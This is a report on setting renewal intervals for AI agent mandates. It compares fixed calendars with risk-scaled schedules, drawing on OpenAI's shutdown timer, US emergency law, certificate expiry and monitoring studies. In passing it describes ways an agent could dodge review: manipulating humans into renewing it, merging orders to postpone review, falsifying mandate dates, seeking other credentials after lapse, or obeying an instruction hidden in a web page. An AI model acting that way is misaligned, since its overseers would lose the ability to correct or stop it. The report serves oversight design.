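# How often a delegated AI mandate should come up for renewal

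## What a renewable mandate is and what the interval decides

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that acts on someone's behalf by doing things like searching, writing messages, buying things, or running other software. Many agents finish their work in minutes, but others are given goals that take weeks or months. In that time, the person who set the goal may change their mind or turn out to have been wrong. One remedy is to have the agent's authority expire unless a human renews it. Proposed renewal intervals range from days to decades.

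A *mandate* is the goal, powers and limits that an agent receives for a continuing task. It comes from a *principal*, the person or organisation on whose authority the agent acts. A *renewal* is the principal's decision to continue, change or end the whole mandate, and the *interval* is the time, or the amount of agent activity, between renewals. A mandate *lapses* when it ends because nobody renewed it. A *fault* is anything that makes continuing the mandate harmful, whether or not the agent is malfunctioning.

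A firm that sells bathroom fittings might give an agent the job of keeping its warehouse supplied for one year. The agent reorders whatever runs low, negotiates prices and delivery dates, takes on new suppliers and drops poor ones. It places about 40 orders a week, worth $20,000 in total. The agent may order 500 taps when the firm needs 50, or obey an instruction that a fraudster has hidden in a supplier's web page. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, covers such cases under "execution errors" and "misaligned goals".

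But suppose the firm also told the agent to buy each item wherever the unit price is lowest. Within a few months, nearly all orders go to one distant supplier, and the nearby one that used to deliver overnight has closed the firm's account. The agent followed the rule on every order, but the rule was wrong because the managers cared about both price and quick delivery and wrote down only price. An agent may notice some mistakes of this sort, and OpenAI wants its models to ask before any high-stakes action when a user seems to have slipped, for instance by leaving out a "not". But an instruction to buy at the lowest price does not look like a slip, so someone who knows what the nearby supplier was worth has to review the mandate itself.

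### Renewal, action approval and monitoring

*Action approval* is consent to a single step, and it can be given while nobody is reconsidering the mandate. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German article on a later version of the Model Spec, relays OpenAI's example of an agent that pays invoices automatically but asks first if the payee's bank details have changed. The human decides on that one payment, and the agent's authority to pay invoices stays the same. The bathroom firm could approve all 40 orders every week, find each one sensible, and still lose its nearby supplier.

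*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a paper from OpenAI, distinguishes between the two kinds of decision when it considers who could have prevented an agent's mistake. The company deploying the agent could have stopped it from acting without explicit approval, or the user could have declined to give it purchasing authority. At renewal, the user decides again whether to grant that authority, this time with some experience of how the agent has used it.

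Monitoring means that people or software watch the agent while it works. A monitor can raise an alarm or halt the agent. If it finds no problem, the agent carries on, even if nobody at the firm still wants the job done. A monitor that checked orders against the lowest-price rule would record a year of perfect compliance. But monitoring can also prompt an early renewal decision. For example, the firm might require one whenever it loses a long-standing supplier. An event that brings the decision forward is called a *trigger*.

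### What the interval counts, and what silence does

An interval set in days, the obvious unit for managers who keep diaries, can cover very different amounts of agent activity. At its usual pace, the purchasing agent places 160 orders and spends $80,000 in a four-week interval. In a busy season with three times the volume, it places 480 orders and spends $240,000 in the same four weeks. If the firm had set the interval at $80,000 of spending instead, the mandate would have come up for renewal after a little over nine days.

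Measuring the interval by money spent also has drawbacks. Dropping a supplier costs nothing on the day, so it doesn't add to the total, and in a quiet season the mandate might go months without review while the market changes. Counting actions would include the dropped supplier, but give it the same weight as an order for washers. Counting steps (each search, comparison or message on the way to an order) tracks how much the agent has done, which is useful when a faster model can fit a month of work into a day, but it is a poor measure of how much was at stake. A firm can combine units and end the interval at whichever limit comes first.

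Whatever the unit, the parties need a rule for what happens if nobody answers when the interval ends. If silence extends the mandate, the renewal date is only an opportunity to object, and an agent can go on buying for a manager who left the firm months ago. If silence ends the mandate, the agent stops, and stock can run out because nobody replied. The second rule is stricter, and it is the only one under which an agent's continued authority shows that somebody decided to renew it, though that person may not have thought about the decision.

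A lapse can also do damage if it interrupts the agent partway through a task, such as when it has cancelled one supplier but not yet confirmed the replacement. OpenAI's advice for crashes and stop-work requests also fits this case. Before irreversible steps, the model should try to limit what an abrupt shutdown would break, for example by saving the current state, documenting what it has done and setting out how to reverse it.

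### The shutdown timer in OpenAI's Model Spec

A similar rule already exists for AI agents. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) state that the company added principles for agents to the Model Spec in September 2025, including that a model should act only within an agreed "scope of autonomy". In the version of 27 October 2025, this scope defines which sub-goals the agent may pursue, which side effects are acceptable (time and money spent, data used) and when it must pause to ask. That is close to a mandate as defined above. The rule has "root" status, so neither developers nor users can override it.

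OpenAI requires a shutdown timer in every scope. When the timer runs out, the agent must stop until someone confirms a new scope. Only the original user or developer can approve a change of scope, and the agent may not step outside it even when doing so seems to be in the user's interest. Sub-agents, to which the agent hands part of the work, fall under the same scope and must respect later changes to it, including an order to stop. OpenAI also suggests keeping the scope as a structured record that the platform can check and enforce. The suggested fields include a latest time and a maximum cost, so the record can set one interval in days and another in money.

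In the same passage, OpenAI says scopes should be narrow, but not so narrow that the user must keep confirming trivial actions, since this "could habituate the user to automatically confirming all requests." In this report, *reflexive approval* means this habit of saying yes without examining what one is approving. OpenAI is discussing approvals of actions here, and it offers no data on whether the same concern applies to renewals, which are rarer and involve a bigger decision.

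It also doesn't name a length for the timer. The closest it comes is a worked example in which a user asks for a business trip to London and the model proposes a budget of $4,000 and a limit of 24 hours for completing the bookings. That limit is a deadline for a job with a natural end. For the bathroom firm, either a single timer set for twelve months or one that goes off every Friday would satisfy the wording.

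It is less clear how far the rule constrains agents in practice. The Model Spec describes intended behaviour and says that OpenAI's production models do not yet fully reflect it. A firm that wants a stronger guarantee would do well to have the agent's payment credentials expire when the mandate does, so that stopping does not depend only on the model's behaviour.

OpenAI has also revised the document since. Its listed changes for 18 August 2026 concern teenagers, false premises, outdated guidance, the limits of what models can do, and unspecified small edits. A larger revision followed on 29 October 2026. Its release note, reproduced in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), mentions new guidance on oversight and revised guidance on side effects. Neither note mentions the shutdown timer, so the clause is best cited as a rule of the October 2025 text.

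Two changes in the newest version of the Model Spec bear on mandates. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new wording and found that the section on controlling side effects had moved from root level to user level, so a user can now explicitly override it. He also found a new section requiring models to actively support oversight, correction and shutdown. He judged the two versions similar overall in philosophy and practice. The section on shutdown matters for any timer, because a mandate's expiry has little effect if the agent works around it.

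### Days or decades

The idea of giving an agent a time limit is older than OpenAI's rule. In a simple form, called shutdown by default, the operators start the agent with a fixed running time, after which it pauses. They then decide whether to stop there or grant a new running time. The method is attractive because operators can trade power for safety by shortening the running time as agents become more dangerous.

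The procedure requires that rewards earned after the pause do not shape, through training, the agent's behaviour before it. Otherwise, training will favour agents that get themselves continued, and the humans will be deliberating over a case that the agent has learned to manipulate.

*An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, by the researcher davidad, is an early draft of a more elaborate scheme, for a system powerful enough to end the most dangerous period of AI development. A top-level policy (the trained rule by which a system chooses its actions) works at a high level of abstraction and delegates detailed tasks to narrow policies with very short time limits. Before anyone deploys the top-level policy, the people with a stake in it receive reports on what it would do and on where the world is heading without it, and decide collectively whether to go ahead.

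In one version of this architecture, from online discussion of shutdown by default, the top-level agent runs for a matter of days before human operators deliberate on whether to redeploy it. The agents beneath it have much tighter limits, and the top-level agent decides whether to redeploy them. This saves the humans a lot of work. If the purchasing agent starts a hundred helpers in a week to do things like compare quotes for tiles, the firm still has only one renewal to decide. The weakness is that the automated renewals apply the top-level agent's instructions, so a helper that finds the cheapest tiles gets renewed because it followed the lowest-price rule.

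In the draft, however, davidad suggested that the founding coalition might set the top-level limit at "some number of decades". Twenty years is about a thousand times as long as a week. The limits differ partly because they serve different purposes. The limit of decades was a compromise between the harm of locking the world into one arrangement for that long and the time researchers would need to solve a more ambitious form of AI alignment. The limit of days gives humans regular occasions to reconsider. The draft also may not reflect davidad's present views, since it is marked as largely outdated in a March 2024 note at the top.

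One argument for time limits applies however often humans check on the agent. *The Open Agency Model*, an essay on a related design, contrasts open-ended goals, which may motivate secret plans to gain power, with bounded tasks that carry limits on time and budget. An agent whose mandate lasts a week has less use for long plans. Critics of time-limited agents point out that other parties with longer horizons can reward the agent now for something that outlasts it. In the purchasing case, this can happen without any scheming. A supplier offers a discount this month in return for a three-year contract, and the agent, judged on this month's prices, signs. The contract still binds after the mandate lapses and the agent and its helpers stop.

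### Too long and too short

If the interval is too long, a fault goes unexamined. With one renewal at the end of the year, the lowest-price rule governs more than $1 million of orders before anyone has to reconsider it. If the interval is too short, the firm spends more staff time on renewals, risks an accidental lapse 52 times a year under weekly renewal, and may end up with a manager who approves without reading. How much that last possibility matters depends on the *catch probability*, the chance that one renewal detects a fault that is present. For a fault that exists from the first day, the average time to detection is the interval divided by the catch probability, provided each renewal has the same independent chance of success. Suppose the firm renews every four weeks and catches such a fault 80% of the time. The fault then lasts five weeks on average. If the firm switches to weekly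 renewals and the manager's attention sags until the catch probability is 20%, the average is still five weeks, but the manager makes four times as many decisions. These percentages are invented, and in practice a manager who overlooked the price rule once will probably overlook it again, so both averages are too optimistic. Still, on this simple model, shortening the interval reduces the average time to detection only if the catch probability falls by a smaller proportion than the interval does.

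## The case for a fixed calendar

That calculation requires numbers that few principals have. The bathroom firm doesn't know its own catch probability and can only guess how it would change if renewals came four times as often. A fixed calendar doesn't require these numbers. The firm writes a lapse date into the mandate, such as the first Monday of each quarter.

Besides saving effort, a fixed calendar helps when people misjudge a mandate's risk, as they often do when they misjudge the mandate itself. The managers who told the agent to buy at the lowest price thought the rule was harmless, so they would have set a long interval if they had relied on their own estimate of the danger. Triggers have the same weakness, since the loss of a long-standing supplier can trigger a review only if someone foresaw that suppliers might leave. A scheduled review happens regardless of what anyone foresaw,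 and a manager who reads through the quarter's orders may notice a problem that nobody had thought to look for.

A date is also hard to put off quietly, because moving it means changing the mandate itself. If the interval depends instead on a risk score or a count of actions, whoever produces the score or count has some control over when the review happens. A manager who is short of time can re-rate the agent as low risk. If the limit is counted in orders, the agent can delay the review by merging forty small orders into one large one, perhaps to save on delivery.

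A fixed calendar also makes missed reviews easy to spot. An auditor who knows that a renewal was due on 6 April can simply ask for the record. If renewals are due "when the risk warrants it", people may argue about whether one was due. Fixed dates also help managers plan. A firm with 30 agents on quarterly mandates can schedule ten renewals a month and give each one to somebody who knows the suppliers. Reviews that depend on activity tend to arrive together in the busy season, when staff have the least time for them.

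### Annual renewal of national emergencies

Since 1976, the United States has put presidents' national emergency declarations on a fixed renewal calendar. Declaring an emergency gives a president powers that Congress has made available only in emergencies. In *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*, Goitein (2025) counts 137 statutory provisions that grant such powers, including powers to freeze Americans' assets without a judge's approval and to take over communications facilities.

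Before 1976, national emergencies declared by US presidents had no end date. In 1972 the Senate set up a committee to study the effects of ending the emergency President Truman had declared in 1950 over the fighting in Korea, the only one its members knew about. The committee found four in force, including one from the bank closures of 1933 and one from a postal strike in 1970. According to the Congressional Research Service report *National Emergency Powers*, the government was by then relying on the 1950 declaration to wage war in Vietnam, and none of the four would end automatically.

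The House added an annual renewal process to the National Emergencies Act during debate in September 1975. Under the Act's text on govinfo, the government's document archive, an emergency ends on its anniversary unless the president continues it. To do so, the president must publish a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and send it to Congress in the ninety days before the anniversary.

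The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* has 91 entries up to June 2026, and about 50 of those emergencies were still in force then. President Carter declared the oldest, concerning Iran, on 14 November 1979 during the hostage crisis, and every president since has renewed it each year. The latest notice, the White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Iran* (2026), extends it past its 47th anniversary. The notice's one-sentence reason is that relations with Iran have not normalised and agreements from January 1981 are still being implemented.

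Other renewals look just as routine. The American Immigration Lawyers Association's *President Trump Issues Continuation of Multiple National Emergencies* (2026) records a single notice in January 2026 that continued five emergencies. The president extended his energy emergency on the same day, and Diamond (2026), in *One Emergency After Another*, notes that he offered no additional explanation. A short notice can follow a long review, so the wording alone doesn't show how much thought went into a renewal.

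The dates on which emergencies ended are better evidence, and they are more favorable to a fixed calendar. Presidents or Congress have ended about 30 of the emergencies on the Brennan Center's list outright. At least seven of those endings came within four days before an anniversary: Panama in 1990, the Taliban in 2002, Yugoslavia in 2003, Iraq and Sierra Leone in 2004, Burundi in 2021 and Zimbabwe in 2024. If the timing had nothing to do with the calendar, even one such case would be slightly surprising. Officials seem to have made a decision because the date was approaching. The success is modest, because the orders on Yugoslavia and the Taliban also amended other emergencies that stayed in force, so some of the restrictions may have continued under those.

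A few emergencies ended because nobody renewed them. President Trump declared one over the security of the electricity grid in May 2020. President Biden suspended the order for 90 days the following January, and no notice of continuation appeared, so under the Act the emergency ended that May. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Declares a National Emergency* (2026) announced a new grid emergency in August 2026. Had the 2020 declaration not lapsed, later presidents could have revived it, as the Korean one was revived for Vietnam.

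The Act also requires Congress to review emergencies on a schedule. According to the text on govinfo, each House "shall meet to consider a vote" every six months on whether to end the emergency. Representative Romano Mazzoli told the House in 1975 that its members were "consciously and deliberately forcing ourselves to come to grips periodically" with emergencies. The Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* (2025) reports that the Senate Foreign Relations Committee reviewed the Iran emergency twice in 1980, under Frank Church, who had led the work behind the Act. For roughly the next 25 years, or about 50 review periods, the Service found no public record of Congress or its committees meeting to discuss ending any emergency.

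Congress now treats the duty as a chance to vote if a member introduces a resolution. By February 2025 members had introduced 16, one of which became law and ended the COVID-19 emergency in 2023. A 1983 Supreme Court decision partly explains this, though the recorded reviews had stopped before then. Since the decision, Congress has needed either the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in each chamber to end an emergency. In 2019 both chambers voted to end an emergency at the southern border, but the president vetoed the resolution.

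One statute set two recurring dates for the same emergencies. An emergency ends if the president misses the renewal date, and presidents have rarely missed it for an emergency they wanted to keep. Congress has missed nearly all of its review dates, which has no effect on the emergency, even though everyone can see the reviews aren't happening. The comparison is imperfect, because presidents want the powers they are renewing and Congress gains little from a review. Still, a firm that schedules quarterly reviews but lets its agent carry on when one is missed may find that its reviews stop happening too.

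The Act is also a weak model for AI mandates because the person who holds the powers renews them. The bathroom firm would be doing the same if it let its purchasing agent decide whether to go on purchasing. American law is stricter about the police in Washington, DC. A president who takes control of the force loses that control after 30 days unless Congress extends it. As that deadline approached in 2025, Goitein reports, President Trump said he would declare a national emergency to keep control if Congress did not act, although none of the 137 provisions gives a president authority over that force. Someone whose authority is about to expire may therefore look for another source of it, so a principal should check whether the agent has other credentials that outlast the mandate.

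A bill before Congress would apply the stricter arrangement to national emergencies in general. According to The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting*, each declaration would last 30 days unless Congress voted to extend it, and the president would have to explain why it was needed. A House committee approved the bill unanimously in 2024, but the full House never voted on it.

### Certificates that expire in 47 days

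Website certificates expire on a much shorter schedule. When a browser connects to a bank's website, the site sends its certificate, a digital document in which an outside issuer vouches that a cryptographic key belongs to that web address. A thief who copies the secret part of the key can pose as the bank until the certificate stops working.

The issuer can revoke a certificate early, but the news then has to reach every browser. Checking with the issuer on each visit slows the page down and reveals which sites people are reading, and sometimes the issuer's server fails to answer. Browsers have often skipped the check or accepted the certificate when they got no answer, and a thief who controls the victim's network connection can block the answer. Expiry avoids these problems because the browser only has to compare the date in the certificate with its own clock. The less reliable revocation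 is, the more protection has to come from a short lifetime.

Issuers and browser makers agree common rules in the CA/Browser Forum. According to a proposal before the Forum, issuers had done nothing as an industry about certain known risks to users, and certificate lifetimes were the greatest mitigation available (CA/Browser Forum, 2019). In April 2025 the Forum adopted a schedule of much deeper cuts to those lifetimes, with 25 of 30 participating issuers in favour (Zacharopoulos, 2025, *Initial Vote Results on Ballot SC-081v3*). The maximum lifetime fell from 398 days to 200 in March 2026, and it will fall to 100 in March 2027 and 47 in March 2029 (*SC081v3 and the 47‑Day Certificate Era*, 2025).

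Before issuing a certificate, an issuer must check that the applicant controls the web address, but it may reuse an earlier check. The same ballot shortens the period for reuse from 398 days to an eventual 10 (Wilson, 2025, *Voting Period Begins*). The maximum age of the check behind a certificate that a browser accepts is the sum of this period and the certificate's lifetime, which falls from 796 days under the old limits to 57 under the final ones.

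If certificates last 47 days, a website needs about eight a year, and most operators will leave the job to software. The software proves to the issuer that it controls the web address, collects the new certificate and installs it, usually without anybody at the bank knowing. If each renewal comes with a new key, a stolen key is useful for at most 47 days instead of 398, or for about 23 days instead of 199 on average if thefts are spread evenly over a certificate's life. If the software keeps the old key, a stolen copy will continue to work after each renewal.

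However, eight renewals a year add no human judgement. The issuer's system checks only who controls the address, so a fraudulent shop that controls its own address passes as easily as a bank does. The purchasing agent's payment credentials could work the same way. Suppose they expire every Friday and software reissues them for as long as the mandate is in force. A fraudster who copies them has a few days to use them, and if the firm ends the mandate, the agent loses its means of payment within a week even if it never receives the order to stop. But while the mandate is in force, the agent still applies the lowest-price rule to every order. A firm that counts the reissues as renewals would believe it reconsiders the mandate 52 times a year, even though nobody reconsiders it at all.

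### What a date achieves when nobody reads the mandate

A lapse date works best for abandoned mandates. Suppose the manager responsible for the purchasing agent leaves the firm and nobody takes over. The mandate lapses because nobody renews it, as it would under OpenAI's shutdown timer. Nobody has to notice the problem, so the catch probability for this fault is effectively 100%. With quarterly renewal, the agent keeps running for six and a half weeks on average, if the manager is equally likely to leave at any point in the quarter, and for thirteen weeks at worst. At $20,000 a week, it places $130,000 of unsupervised orders on average and $260,000 at most. Halving the renewal interval halves both figures.

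The lowest-price rule is different because the firm still wants its warehouse supplied, so somebody will renew the mandate. Whether that person catches the fault depends on what they read and how carefully. If they sign without looking, the probability of catching it is zero, whatever the renewal interval. The 47 years of Iran renewals show that a yearly deadline can secure a signature every time, but not how often the signer seriously considered whether the emergency should continue.

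A lapse also does not reverse anything. The National Emergencies Act preserves any action already taken, and any rights, duties and penalties that arose before the end date. Likewise, the three-year contract that the purchasing agent signed to get a discount remains in force after the agent's mandate lapses.

A hard date also risks an accidental lapse, and both institutions leave some room for error. Presidents can renew up to ninety days early. The certificate issuer DigiCert limits its certificates to 199 days so that a small error doesn't take them past the 200 days the rules now allow. A firm could likewise hold its renewal meeting two weeks before the mandate lapses, to leave time to find a deputy if the manager is ill.

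### A quarter can hold a hundred actions or a million

The main objection to a fixed calendar is that equal intervals can contain very different amounts of activity. The difference was threefold in the purchasing agent's busy season, but it can be far larger. One agent may take a hundred actions in a quarter and another a million. A fault that costs ten cents per action would then cost $10 for the first agent and $100,000 for the second by the same review date. A quarterly review of an agent that has done almost nothing also takes an afternoon that staff could have spent on a busier one.

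This is a sound objection to using a calendar alone. It has less force if the calendar only sets the longest a mandate can run, and other rules can bring renewal forward. The bathroom firm could have the mandate lapse after 13 weeks or $300,000 of orders, whichever comes first, and come up for renewal immediately if the firm loses a long-standing supplier. In an ordinary quarter the agent spends $260,000, so the mandate lapses at 13 weeks. In the busy season, at $60,000 a week, the agent reaches the spending limit after five weeks. In a slow season, at $5,000 a week, it would take 60 weeks to reach that limit, so the mandate lapses at 13 weeks.

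A renewal rule based only on activity works worst when a power goes unused. There is no activity to count toward a review, yet the power remains available, and the people who remember why it exists move on. The emergency declared during the Korean War had been in force for more than twenty years when the US Senate began to look into it.

An outer limit holds only if the other rules can shorten the interval but never lengthen it. A low risk score may let the firm skip an extra review in week five, but it can't postpone the one due in week 13. Only a decision on the whole mandate should start a new 13-week period. When the agent loses a supplier, the manager may review only that supplier. If this counted as a renewal, a series of narrow reviews could postpone a full one indefinitely.

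Even then, a mandate should state how the year is counted. The Brennan Center says that a second Iran emergency, declared on 15 March 1995, "technically lapsed" for two months in 2018, because the president had issued a one-year extension on 13 January 2017 and the next notice came on 12 March 2018. That is right if each year runs from the date of the notice. Under the Act, though, the year runs from the anniversary of the declaration, and both notices fell within the ninety days before 15 March, so on that reading there was no gap. Counting from a fixed anniversary lets a manager renew early without losing time.

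Someone other than the party under the limit should also record the dates. According to the 2019 proposal at the CA/Browser Forum, some issuers had backdated certificates more than once to get around rules that took effect on a set day. An agent could likewise falsify the dates if it keeps its own log of when its mandate began or can edit the shared diary.

The firm still has to decide how long the outer limit should be. The institutions here use a year, 30 days and 47 days, which suit their own purposes. Choosing a number requires some of the risk estimate that the calendar was supposed to avoid, but in a simpler form. The firm can ask what it would lose if every safeguard except the date failed. If the spending counter broke in the busy season, the agent could place $780,000 of orders in 13 weeks. If the firm couldn't survive that, 13 weeks is too long, however rarely the counter breaks.

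## The case for scaling the interval to risk

The answer to that question depends on the agent. An agent that can spend only $200 a week on stationery could place $2,600 of orders in 13 weeks, while the purchasing agent could place $780,000. If both mandates lapse every quarter, the managers give as much attention to stationery as to the firm's main suppliers.

Scaling the interval to risk directs more attention to the mandates where a fault is more likely or would do more harm. A firm with 30 agents on quarterly mandates makes 120 renewal decisions a year. If it renews the six riskiest mandates monthly and the other 24 every six months, it still makes 120 decisions, but it reviews the riskiest mandates three times as often as before. The firm can sort the mandates by risk before the agents start work, or it can lengthen or shorten each interval based on the agent's record.

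### Risk tiers set in advance

Sorting in advance means putting mandates into tiers and giving each tier a renewal interval. The bathroom firm might renew monthly any mandate that lets an agent sign contracts, drop suppliers or spend more than $5,000 a week, and renew the rest every six months. The purchasing agent's mandate allows all three, so it belongs in the monthly tier.

Researchers, AI developers and officials who met in Singapore in May 2026 endorsed the same general idea for overseeing agents. They think humans should make decisions at defined points, and whoever deploys an agent should match the amount of intervention to the risk, reversibility and sensitivity of its actions. They also think agents should earn autonomy by showing that they are reliable, and that developers should use performance data to decide when to loosen approval requirements, instead of setting the level of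 autonomy only once.

The Singapore principle mostly concerns approving actions and sets no intervals. Applying it to renewal requires some care, because a mandate can be riskier than any single action taken under it, as the loss of the nearby supplier showed. The tier should therefore depend on the worst outcome the mandate permits, even if the agent's typical action is harmless.

The United States has tried something closer to tiered renewal in research on people. Under a federal policy called the Common Rule, a committee called an institutional review board approves each study and reviews it again while it runs. Before the policy's 2018 revision, boards had to repeat the review at intervals appropriate to the degree of risk, and at least once a year. The US health department, HHS, explains that the revised text keeps that wording but adds exceptions. Annual review is no longer mandatory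 for studies that qualify for a faster form of approval, mostly minimal-risk research, or for studies that have finished their interventions and are only analysing data or collecting results from patients' ordinary care. A board can still choose to review such a study, but it has to record why.

In its guidance on the change, HHS advised boards to keep annual review for two kinds of study that the exceptions would otherwise cover. The first is a study in which nobody has enrolled and no new risks have appeared, since its procedures may still carry more than minimal risk once recruitment begins. The second is a study that a full board has judged to be minimal risk although it fits none of the standard low-risk categories. By contrast, HHS saw little use in reviewing a study that had closed recruitment and ended its interventions, because the board would have no consent form to reapprove or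 treatment to assess.

The same reasoning applies to AI mandates. An agent that is authorized to sign contracts but hasn't signed any resembles the study with no participants. A firm that put it in the low tier because of its inactivity would be making the mistake HHS warned about. An agent that has finished its purchases and is only compiling a report on them can safely go longer between renewals.

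### What happened after annual reviews ended

Tsan (2025), in *Impact of the Revised Common Rule on Enhancing Human Research Subject Protections*, looked for effects of the revision at 107 to 109 hospitals and research centres of the US Department of Veterans Affairs, using data from 2016 to 2024. Institutions had to comply from January 2019. Compliance officers at these sites audit about a third of active studies each year. The share of audited studies that needed continuing review fell from 83% to 47%, so the revision saved a lot of work.

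Serious, unexpected harms related to research showed no significant trend, but three measures of compliance got worse. The share of consent forms that were missing or unsigned rose from 0.03% to 0.12%, and the share of missing privacy authorisations rose from 0.56% to 0.85%. The number of studies in which researchers kept working after a review had lapsed rose from none in 2016 to two out of 1,501 in 2024. Tsan had earlier suspected the pandemic, but because the problems continued after 2022, he concluded that the revision was largely responsible.

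Tsan's yearly figures don't support so firm a conclusion. The rate of missing consent had already reached 0.11% in 2018, before the new rule applied. It peaked at 0.39% in 2021, then fell to 0.06% in 2022. The rate of lapsed reviews is also a poor measure, because it leaves out every study that the revision released from annual review. The failure rate for privacy authorisations supports his view best, because it stayed at or below 0.66% until 2018 and has been higher in every year since. But the revision also changed consent forms and moved many multi-site studies to a single board, and his figures don't separate studies that lost their annual review from studies that kept it, which would be the most useful comparison.

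The finding on serious harms is reassuring but weak. Auditors recorded between 13 and 39 such events a year, few enough that a real increase could easily go unnoticed. The rate in 2024 was twice the rate in 2016, though lower than in 2018. One big health system made a large cut in reviews of low-risk work with no obvious surge in injuries, but it is still unclear whether the cut did any harm.

### Why a clean review justifies a longer interval

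A tier assigned in advance stays the same however the agent behaves. But the principal learns something about the mandate at each renewal, and can calculate how much using Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence.

Suppose the firm has 100 new mandates, each with a 20% chance of being mistaken, and a catch probability of 50%. Twenty of the mandates are mistaken, and the first round of renewals catches ten of those. Of the 90 that pass, ten are mistaken, or 11%. The second round catches five more and leaves five among 85, or 6%. After a third round the figure is 3%. In general, if the initial chance is *p* and the catch probability is *c*, the chance that a mandate is still mistaken after *n* clean reviews is

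p(1 − c)ⁿ / [p(1 − c)ⁿ + 1 − p].

The first review of a mandate has a 10% chance of finding a fault. If the earlier reviews find nothing, the second has a 5.6% chance and the third 2.9%. Each review takes an afternoon, so the firm gets most of the benefit from the early ones and can space out the rest. The right spacing also depends on the cost of each week a fault goes uncorrected, which the cost formula in the next section includes.

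This calculation assumes that each review has an independent chance of catching a mistake. Suppose instead that half of all mistakes are obvious to the manager and the other half are invisible to her. The average catch probability is still 50%, and the chance of a mistake after one clean review is still 11%. But further reviews by her catch nothing, so the chance stays at 11%. The firm can't tell the two situations apart, because both produce a string of clean reviews. The managers who wrote the lowest-price rule probably can't see that it is a mistake. Having someone else do the second renewal, such as a warehouse supervisor who knows why the nearby supplier mattered, would help more than having the same manager do it again.

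Careless reviews also provide much less assurance than they seem to. If each review has a 10% chance of catching a mistaken mandate, there is still an 8% chance that the mandate is mistaken after ten clean reviews, compared with 6% after two careful ones.

A third complication is that a sound mandate can become mistaken, for instance when a supplier changes hands. If the chance of this is 2% each month and each review has a 50% chance of catching the mistake, then even after a long run of clean monthly reviews, the chance that the mandate is mistaken is still about 2% just after a review and 4% just before the next. With quarterly reviews, those figures are 6% and 12%. A long clean record therefore justifies a longer interval, but only up to a point.

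### A scheduler that lengthens and resets

A working version of such a rule exists in software. *Cadence* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for coding agents in which one language model inspects the work of another. The interval between inspections is a number of steps, each consisting of one round of reasoning and an action such as opening a file or running a test.

The first inspection comes at step 5. The inspecting model reads everything the agent has done since the last inspection, along with the action it is about to take. If the work is on track or has only minor lapses, the model allows the action, gives the agent some advice, and lengthens the interval by two steps, up to a maximum of 20. If the agent is stuck or about to make things worse, the model discards the action, tells the agent to try again with new guidance, and resets the interval to five steps. An agent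 that keeps passing is inspected at steps 5, 12, 21, 32, 45 and so on.

The case for varying the interval came from a preliminary study of 300 tasks, each a real bug or feature request from a public Python project. Without a monitor, the agent solved 145 and failed 155. Wang and colleagues then repeated all 300 with inspections at fixed intervals of 3, 5, 9 and 15 steps. Of the tasks it had failed, the agent solved 37 (23.87%) when inspected every 3 steps and 22 (14.19%) when inspected every 15. Of the tasks it had solved alone, it solved at least 88.28% again at every interval. Close supervision therefore helped on the tasks where the agent had difficulty and made little difference on the others.

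Some of the rescued tasks may not be to the monitor's credit, because an agent that fails a task once may solve it on a second attempt with no help. The drop from 37 tasks to 22 is better evidence, because it compares two intervals on the same tasks. The grouping is also hard to apply in practice, because Wang and colleagues sorted the tasks by results they already had, while a principal who sets an interval has to infer a mandate's group from the reviews so far. The scheduler does the same, on the assumption that an agent that has just passed an inspection will probably pass the next.

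In the main experiment, with a different model as the agent, success rose from 17.00% without a monitor to 42.33% with Cadence. Most of that gain doesn't come from the variable interval. Wang and colleagues also ran fixed schedules with the same two verdicts, which isolates the effect of the timing:

| Schedule | Tasks solved | Inspections per task |
|---|---|---|
| Variable, starting at 5 steps | 42.33% | 5.9 |
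| Fixed, every 3 steps | 45.67% | 12.5 |
| Fixed, every 5 steps | 42.00% | 8.0 |
| Fixed, every 7 steps | 33.33% | 5.1 |

Inspecting every 3 steps did about three percentage points better than the variable schedule, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.24), but it took twice as many inspections. The variable schedule matched inspection every 5 steps with about a quarter fewer inspections. Its only advantage is that it saves inspections, which matters more when the reviewers are human, because their time costs more than a model's.

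Success fell to 37.00% when the interval grew by four steps instead of two after a good inspection, and to 34.00% when it grew by six. With six, the variable schedule did no better than a simpler monitor that gave only advice every 5 steps. Each setting was run only once, but the results suggest that a firm should lengthen the interval slowly after good inspections.

Monitoring an agent during a task differs from renewing its mandate in who inspects and what they examine. The monitor was a model, which doesn't get bored, and it checked the agent's work against a fixed task. Nobody asked whether the bug was worth fixing. A human who reconsiders a mandate four times a year also gets far less feedback than a monitor that checks every few steps.

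### The same rule measured in weeks

On a schedule of this kind, the purchasing agent's first interval could be two weeks. Each clean renewal would add two weeks, up to the 13-week outer limit, and a serious fault would return the interval to two weeks. If nothing goes wrong, renewals would fall in weeks 2, 6, 12, 20, 30 and 42, and the mandate would end with the year in week 52.

That makes seven reviews, counting the decision at the end of the year. If each review has a 50% chance of catching a fault, one present from the first day lasts 14.7 weeks on average with seven evenly spaced reviews, compared with 7.7 weeks on the lengthening schedule. At $20,000 a week, the firm places about $140,000 less under the faulty rule on the lengthening schedule.

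The lengthening schedule is worse for faults that appear later. If a fault is equally likely to arise at any point in the year, the next review comes 4.5 weeks later on average, compared with 3.7 weeks under even spacing. The better schedule therefore depends on when faults arise. Early reviews are better for catching a mistaken instruction, which is there from the start, while evenly spaced reviews suit a market that keeps shifting.

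### Why an incident justifies a shorter one

Resetting the interval after a serious fault makes sense if one incident makes another more likely. Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, tested whether it does, using a type of model that seismologists also use for aftershocks. In a Hawkes process, the rate of incidents at time *t* is

λ(t) = μ + Σ φ(t − tᵢ),

where μ is a background rate, tᵢ is the time of each past incident, and φ is the amount that an incident adds to the rate, which shrinks as time passes. If an agent normally makes one error an hour, for example, an error might push the rate up to two an hour for a few minutes.

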